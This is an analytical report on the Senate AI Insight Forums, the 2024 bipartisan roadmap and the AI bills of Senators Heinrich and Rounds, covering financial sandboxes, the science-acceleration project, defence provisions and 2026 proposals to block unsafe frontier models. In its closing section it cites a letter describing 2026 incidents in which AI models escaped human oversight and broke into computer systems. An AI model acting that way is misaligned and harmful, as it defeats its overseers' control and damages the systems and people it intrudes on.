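As the third request shows, the senators left nearly all their original questions to the committees after a forum on catastrophic risk and months of discussion. They did not set a threshold for mandatory testing, propose a licence for developers or endorse the new regulatory agency that Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, had called for after the first forum.

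### Closed doors and company executives

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, objected to the first forum before it began. Warren argued that billionaires who wanted to lobby for rules protecting their near-monopolies could do so in public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*. Hawley refused to attend. He called the event "a giant cocktail party for Big Tech" (Communications Daily, 2023) and accused Schumer of inviting monopolists to advise Congress on how to make them more money.

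Both were worried about the companies' influence over regulation. Companies that expect regulation have a strong interest in shaping it, and a large company can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small rival. If executives make their case in private, neither their rivals nor the public can answer it. Hawley's alternative was a bill with Blumenthal that would require companies to get licences for high-risk AI systems.

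Rounds replied that guests might be "a little bit more candid" behind closed doors, and that the senators had invited screenwriters and teachers as well as executives. Participants also told Miller they could speak more freely than at a hearing, and the senators later published links to the experts' written statements.

But the need for candour is a weak defence of holding the first forum in private. Musk talked about existential risk, Zuckerberg about open-source models and IBM's Arvind Krishna about his opposition to licensing, according to an attendee quoted by Fortune (2023). All three had already taken those positions publicly. The day after the forum, Schumer and Rounds said that at least some later meetings would probably be open to reporters, but Miller still described the series as private when it ended.

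The complaint that company executives had too much weight applies to some forums more than others. Miller estimated that about 60% of the guests at the first forum were prominent figures from technology companies. Across the first six forums, 44 of the 108 experts came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who spoke at the fourth forum, disliked the balance of the first but welcomed the "more diverse voices" that followed. The ninth forum tilted back towards industry, and its 21 guests included representatives of only two civil liberties groups and one union.

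### Spending without rules, or too much of both

In May 2024, a coalition of civil-society groups answered the roadmap with a "shadow report". The coalition included the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies. The groups argued that the senators had served industry's interests and that the public needed enforceable rules. The roadmap's wording supports much of their case. The senators proposed a dollar figure for research funding, but on risks they mostly encouraged committees to "explore", "consider" or "investigate".

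The senators' answer was that claiming "pride of ownership" would make committees less willing to take up their ideas, as Rounds explained in December 2023. He had said from the beginning that they were "not taking ownership of the concept". Committee chairs guard their jurisdiction, so a finished regulatory bill from Schumer's office might well have annoyed the people whose votes it needed.

This explains why the senators did not write a bill, but not why they could name a sum for spending and no test that a dangerous model must pass. They probably published what they agreed on. Their experts had agreed about research money and disagreed about catastrophic risk, and the senators differed over regulation. The critics were right that the result favoured spending, though a bolder document might have lost the support of Rounds or Young, and so its claim to be bipartisan.

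Other critics thought the senators were moving towards too much government. At the national security forum, Matthew Biggs, who leads a union of professional and technical workers, objected to "throwing billions of dollars out the window" on technology whose value was uncertain. The same objection could be made to the roadmap's spending target, because the senators gave no budget for each programme and no way to judge whether the spending had worked.

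The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who attended the innovation forum, had just published a manifesto that appeared to equate AI regulation with murder. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a more useful objection at the elections forum. She pointed out that voter intimidation is already illegal, with or without AI, and that a badly drafted labelling rule could cover harmless automatic captions. Ted Cruz made a related criticism, that Congress was helping large companies regulate their rivals, although he and Hawley would draw opposite conclusions from it.

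The senators had partly accepted this argument. Young said in 2023 that their strategy was to start with existing laws and adapt them as needed. They also supported, in the roadmap, a study of federal laws and regulations that affect AI innovation, including smaller companies' ability to compete.

### The bills that followed

Schumer promised in June 2023 that legislation would take months, not years. Heinrich, more cautious, predicted in September that a package might pass in 2024. In December, Rounds said the group was considering "five or six" bills but declined to name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

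It is still unclear which bills he meant. The senators cited six by number in the roadmap, which looks like an answer:

- the CREATE AI Act;
- the Future of AI Innovation Act;
- the AI Grand Challenges Act, on prize competitions;
- a bill to measure automation's effects on jobs;
- a bill to let small businesses use federally backed loans for software;
- the AI Advancement Act, which the four senators had introduced themselves.

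But senators did not introduce the second and third until spring 2024, so the match in number may be a coincidence. Rounds also unveiled five bills in August 2024, according to Mintz's *Senator Rounds (R-SD) Unveils Five AI Bills for Congress to Consider* (2024). Those were his own proposals, whereas earlier he had been speaking for the group.

By January 2024 the four had given up on a comprehensive bill. Young said committees would take charge, The Washington Times (2024) reported. A month later he expected markups "in March or April", according to Nextgov's *Senate committees to start marking up AI bills soon, senator says* (2024). Rounds discussed specific legislation with the Finance Committee and thought health care might come first. When the roadmap appeared in May, Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group releases sweeping AI report* (2024) warned that little floor time remained before the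 election.

On 31 July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the CREATE AI Act and several other AI bills, the largest group to reach a vote. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law. Other bills covered testing facilities, voluntary guidelines for outside audits of AI systems, scholarships and a public education campaign. The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, as introduced, would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, in areas such as housing and employment, to report on those systems to the Secretary of Commerce.

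The committee also approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had written. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it in December 2024 but the House did not, so its sponsors reintroduced it in the next Congress. President Trump signed it in May 2025. The AI Working Group had supported considering legislation of this kind, but Cruz and Klobuchar deserve most of the credit.

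None of the six bills cited in the roadmap became law on its own before that Congress ended in January 2025. Parts of the AI Advancement Act passed in the December 2023 defence bill, including a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws in AI models used by the Pentagon. Rounds had said that bill's AI provisions were "not going to be enough".

Congress did not pass the emergency spending bill either. Schumer and Rounds had wanted to deal with elections first, and the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI and elections on the day the roadmap came out, but none went any further before Americans voted that November.

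## The co-chairs' other bills and their positions on regulating AI

Three months after the roadmap came out, Rounds introduced five AI bills. Heinrich joined him on one of them in 2025, and the two have since started a joint project to speed up American science. Their views on regulation are less clear than their bills, because there is little public record of where either man stands on the questions that dominated the autumn of 2026.

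### Rounds's package of August 2024

Senator Rounds' announcement, *Rounds Introduces Artificial Intelligence Policy Package*, presented the five bills as a result of the AI Insight Forums. It called them bipartisan but named no co-sponsors.

| Bill | What it would do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| GUIDE AI Act | Create a central exchange for biomedical data, run through the National Institutes of Health, its medical library and the NAIRR | Expired in January 2025 |
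| Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act | Let financial companies test AI products under relaxed rules | Expired, then returned in July 2025 with Heinrich as a co-sponsor |
| Consumers LEARN AI Act | Produce a national AI literacy strategy, guidance on particular uses and a media campaign | Expired in January 2025 |
| Increasing AI Transparency in Financial Services Act | Require reports on how regulators treat AI in finance | Expired in January 2025 |
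| Defense Department pilot (no short title) | Try out AI software for running military depots, shipyards and factories | Entered the Senate's draft of the fiscal 2025 defence bill |

The GUIDE AI Act relied partly on the NAIRR, which was only a pilot. The LEARN AI Act overlapped with another senator's bill for a public education campaign, which the Commerce Committee had approved a few weeks earlier. The financial services bill has advanced furthest of the four standalone bills and has drawn the most opposition.

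### How the financial sandboxes would work

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a company try out a new product for a limited time with some rules relaxed. Regulators wrote many financial rules before AI could give financial advice or review loan applications. A bank that can't tell whether such a product is legal may never build it, so regulators can't use it to learn how to improve the rules.

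Rounds reintroduced his bill as S. 2528 on 29 July 2025 with Heinrich, Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, as recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025). It would require seven federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, to set up "AI Innovation Labs". The labs would serve the companies that these agencies regulate. Under the U.S. Senate text, a trial would go like this:

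1. The company applies to its main regulator. It names the regulation that it wants waived or changed, proposes another way to comply, and explains how it would manage the risks. It also proposes an end date and limits on the product's growth.
2. The regulator has 120 days to decide and can take another 120. If it still hasn't decided by then, the application automatically counts as approved.
3. The regulator must approve the application if the company shows that it more likely than not meets the bill's tests. The regulator can add conditions.
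4. The trial runs for at least a year. During it, the regulator can enforce the waived rule only in the way the approved plan sets out. Other financial regulators can't enforce it at all unless the plan lets them.

Suppose a lender wants a chatbot to handle complaints, and a regulation requires a human employee to sign each reply. The lender could ask its regulator to accept a weekly check of a sample of replies instead. If the regulator agreed, it could punish the lender for skipping the weekly check but not for omitting the signatures.

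The bill sets five tests for a product, none of which directly addresses whether customers would be worse off. The product must serve the public interest, improve access to financial services, or promote consumer protection. It must also bring a benefit such as efficiency or innovation, pose no systemic risk to the financial system, fit the purposes of the anti-money-laundering laws, and pose no risk to national security.

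The 2025 bill is more cautious than its predecessor. The Senate's 2024 version would have let companies seek waivers from federal statutes as well as regulations, and gave agencies 90 days, plus another 90, to decide on requests. It preserved only the agencies' power to act against fraud. The 2025 bill also preserves their power to act against "unsafe or unsound" practices, a term bank supervisors use for conduct that endangers a bank.

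### The consumer-protection objection

In *Oppose the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2026), 90 civil rights, consumer and other groups asked the House Financial Services Committee to reject the companion bill, H.R. 4801. They argued that companies would profit from the experiments while customers bore the harm. For example, an AI lending system can charge some racial groups more, and an automated fraud check can freeze an innocent person's account. If many banks rely on the same few models, they could all make the same mistake at once. Five months earlier, 64 groups had sent a letter with the same title (2025) that named Rounds's bill as well.

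Consumer Reports' *H.R. 4801, Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025) objected to the premise, arguing that companies should not escape consumer protection law "simply because they are using AI". This is a good point, because an outdated rule is presumably outdated for everyone, and a regulator could change it for everyone.

The 90 groups overstated the Senate bill's effect when they wrote that companies could use AI "without regulatory supervision, oversight, or enforcement". The regulator would still enforce the substitute plan and could act against fraud. The 2025 Senate text also leaves statutes in force, including the ban on discrimination in lending, but agencies often put the detailed duties in regulations, which companies could ask to have waived.

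The groups have a stronger case about stopping a trial that goes wrong. If a company breaks the terms of its plan, the agency can apply penalties it has written in advance. But if the company keeps to the plan and the product still endangers customers, the bill directs the agency to seek a federal court order to halt it. An AI product can reach many people while a court considers the request. The automatic approval is also hard to defend, because it would reward companies for applying to an agency that is short of staff.

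Rounds said the labs would "strike a balance between encouraging innovation and maintaining consumer protection", according to Ripon Advance's *Hill, Steil, Rounds propose bill to unleash AI innovation*. Heinrich's office went further, saying in *Heinrich, Rounds, Tillis, Kim Reintroduce Legislation Supporting AI Innovation in Financial Services* that the bill would "establish regulatory guardrails". That description doesn't fit well with a bill whose main effect is to exempt companies from regulations. Two small changes would make it more accurate: letting agencies suspend a dangerous trial before going to court, and treating an agency's silence as a refusal.

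The House committee approved H.R. 4801 by 33 votes to 19 on 13 May 2026, according to the debt collectors' trade group ACA International (2026). The committee sent an amended version to the full House in June. The Senate bill went to the Banking Committee in July 2025, and no vote on it has been reported since.

### Making science ten times faster

On 5 May 2025, Heinrich and Rounds launched the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP), which aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030. They asked researchers, companies and the public for ideas on data, computing, AI, collaboration, and the processes that bring discoveries to market. Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Rounds Seeking Public Input on Initiative* compared the project to building the interstate highways. The project's goals include connecting fusion power to the grid before 2030 and getting new treatments to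 patients in months.

The senators set the goal of making science ten times faster before they had a way to measure its speed. Their *ASAP Request for Information* asked the public which measures already existed and which still had to be invented. Nobody can tell whether the goal has been met without agreeing on what to count, and counting papers or patents would reward quantity. Some delays in research have little to do with data or computers. A cancer drug trial has to run long enough to show whether patients live longer, even if an AI system found the drug quickly.

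The more modest claim behind ASAP is stronger. In support of the senators' first ASAP bill, Josh New of SeedAI pointed out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, worked because scientists had spent decades building the data it learned from. Companies have little reason to collect data that their rivals can use for free, so the government has good reason to pay for it.

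### The Homestake AI Act

That first bill, the Homestake AI Act (S. 4991), came on 15 July 2026, more than a year after the request for ideas. The two offices keep the responses private, so outsiders can't trace how those ideas shaped the bill. The White House's AI Action Plan had already suggested a programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands, according to Axios' *Sen. Todd Young readies AI biotech bill package* (2025).

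Under the U.S. Senate's *Homestake AI Act of 2026* (2026), the Energy Department would collect animals, plants, fungi and microbes from at least five unusual places. It would sequence their whole genomes and catalogue their metabolites, the small molecules that living things make and use. It would look for sites with extreme heat or pressure, sites at risk of destruction before 2050, and sites likely to yield treatments for cancer, diabetes or dementia. Collection would stop five years after the bill became law. The department would also have to plan a storage site that could survive earthquakes, wildfires and meteor strikes.

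The sponsors cite the Gila monster, a desert lizard that can live on a few meals a year. A hormone in its venom slows digestion, and the hormone's discovery helped lead to the diabetes drug Ozempic, according to Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Introduces Legislation to Expedite Scientific Research on Diseases*. The example supports studying unusual animals more than it supports mass sequencing, because researchers found the hormone by studying the venom's chemistry, not by searching the lizard's genome.

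At least one site must be a mine deeper than 4,500 feet with an underground science facility. The bill's name suggests that the likely choice is the old Homestake gold mine in South Dakota, now home to the Sanford Underground Research Facility. The department could also favour its own land, including its national laboratories, two of which are in New Mexico. The senators wrote the criteria with their own states in mind, or at least did nothing to avoid that appearance, though this doesn't make the sites bad ones.

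The bill would create data that others could use to train AI systems but, despite its title, would not require anyone to use AI. It would open the database to people in the United States and require the department to keep the data from adversary nations and foreign persons as far as practicable. That restriction is hard to reconcile with two other provisions. One would let the department use an existing database such as that of the National Center for Biotechnology Information, which scientists worldwide can search, and the other would require it to coordinate with projects in allied countries.

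OpenAI, Microsoft and several South Dakota universities support the bill. It authorizes "such sums as are necessary", so later appropriations would set the amount of funding. The Senate sent it to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, where Heinrich is the senior Democrat. If the bill expires with this Congress, Heinrich may be in line to chair the committee that would handle a new version.

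### What reached the defence laws

The yearly defence bill has been the co-chairs' most reliable route into law since 2023, as it was for Heinrich and Portman before. Two provisions of the fiscal 2024 NDAA match proposals in the AI Working Group's AI Advancement Act:

- **Section 1542** told the Pentagon to develop a "bug bounty" for outsiders who find flaws in its large AI models.
- **Section 1545** ordered a study of the weaknesses of military AI applications, including their security and accuracy.

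Both are useful, because the Pentagon needs to know how an enemy could fool its systems, and outsiders often find flaws the builders missed. But the two measures cover only the military's own use of AI, and one is a study.

Rounds's pilot for depots and shipyards was in the Senate's draft of the fiscal 2025 bill, but negotiators from the two chambers drop many such provisions, and no confirmation has turned up that this one survived. Later defence laws contain more AI provisions, which are difficult to credit to particular senators because a proposal loses its sponsor's name once a committee folds it into the main text. As chair of the cybersecurity subcommittee, Rounds may well have shaped more of them than the public can see.

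### State AI laws

In 2025, Ted Cruz and other Republicans tried to use a large budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The House version would have blocked enforcement for ten years, and the Senate version used federal broadband money to pressure states. Supporters argued that a start-up can't follow 50 sets of rules. Opponents answered that Congress had passed almost no rules of its own, so blocking the state laws would leave nothing to replace them.

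On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Tillis voted no, so Heinrich and Rounds both voted to remove it.

The co-chairs' votes to remove the moratorium are weak evidence that they oppose preemption. Cruz also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, and he continued to support preemption. The vote shows that neither co-chair would insist on that moratorium in that bill. It doesn't settle whether they would accept preemption in exchange for federal safety rules, the bargain on offer by September 2026. Neither appears to have taken a public position on that bargain.

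Their earlier remarks suggest different positions. Rounds's worry that strict rules would drive AI development abroad also supports a single, lighter national standard. Heinrich's list of AI's risks, according to his office, covers civil liberties, privacy and intellectual property, all areas where states have been active. These are inferences, and either senator could vote the other way.

### Chip exports to China

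American companies design most of the specialised chips used for advanced AI. Supporters of export controls want to slow China's progress by denying it the best chips. Critics reply that China will then build its own and American companies will lose the sales that pay for their research.

In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, but negotiators dropped the requirement from the final law. A senator's vote on the whole bill is weak evidence of his view on that provision. Heinrich and Rounds came closest to a joint position in the 2024 roadmap, in which they and two colleagues asked committees to examine security features built into high-end chips. Neither appears to have said since then whether such chips should be sold to China. Both often talk about staying ahead of China, but so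 do people on each side of the export debate.

### The power to block unsafe models

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The bill would apply to the most capable models, such as those from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company could challenge the decision in court. Developers would also have a "duty of care", a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The draft would override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

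The three senators in charge were Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, who represents South Dakota with Rounds. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that Thune wanted a "light touch" but said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me". President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But Thune thought Trump was "not really dug in", *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) reported nine days later.

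Other senators wanted more regulation. According to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry. In October, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) reported that Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had proposed mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing.

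The caucus co-chairs, Heinrich and Rounds, do not appear in these accounts. No evidence has turned up that either senator sponsored a bill with a power to block AI models, or took a public position for or against one. They may have a position and may have argued for it in private. Rounds did join Cantwell in urging the White House to build a strong, coordinated approach to AI, but that is a much weaker step than sponsoring a binding law.

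Heinrich and Rounds differ more in their speeches than in their bills. Heinrich talks more about guardrails, yet he co-sponsored the sandbox bill. His 2023 call for tests concerned systems that control cars or machinery, and the roadmap left committees to decide whether tests should be mandatory. Heinrich's *American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)* page promises "responsible development and use" of artificial general intelligence but mentions no rule to ensure it.

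### Are targeted bills enough?

The main argument for the co-chairs' narrow bills is that Congress can pass them. The forums produced no comprehensive law, and in mid-September 2026 Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described consensus as elusive. By early December Congress had not passed any of the proposals to regulate the most capable models, though it had enacted a bug bounty. Narrow bills also do less damage if they turn out to be wrong, which matters because AI changes quickly, and data and computing power for scientists would be useful under any system of regulation.

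I think this defence is weaker now than it was in 2023. Most of the narrow bills have not passed either, so outside the defence bill the co-chairs can't claim that limiting their ambitions got results. The danger is also no longer hypothetical. In a letter of 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies cited incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight and broke into computer systems (ARI 2026). They argued that voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

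None of the co-chairs' bills would meet those demands. The August 2024 package, ASAP and the two defence provisions would not require a company to test a model before release, or block the release, even if the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The CREATE AI Act would help outside researchers study models but would not require companies to hand theirs over.

A senator can still vote for both kinds of bill, to speed up science and to create a power to block dangerous models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode all signed the September letter and also endorse ASAP. Only the sandbox bill conflicts with stricter regulation, since it would loosen existing rules before Congress has written new ones. The fair complaint against Heinrich and Rounds is that they have not publicly given their judgement on the hardest question of 2026,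 when their years of learning about AI would have made it useful to their colleagues.
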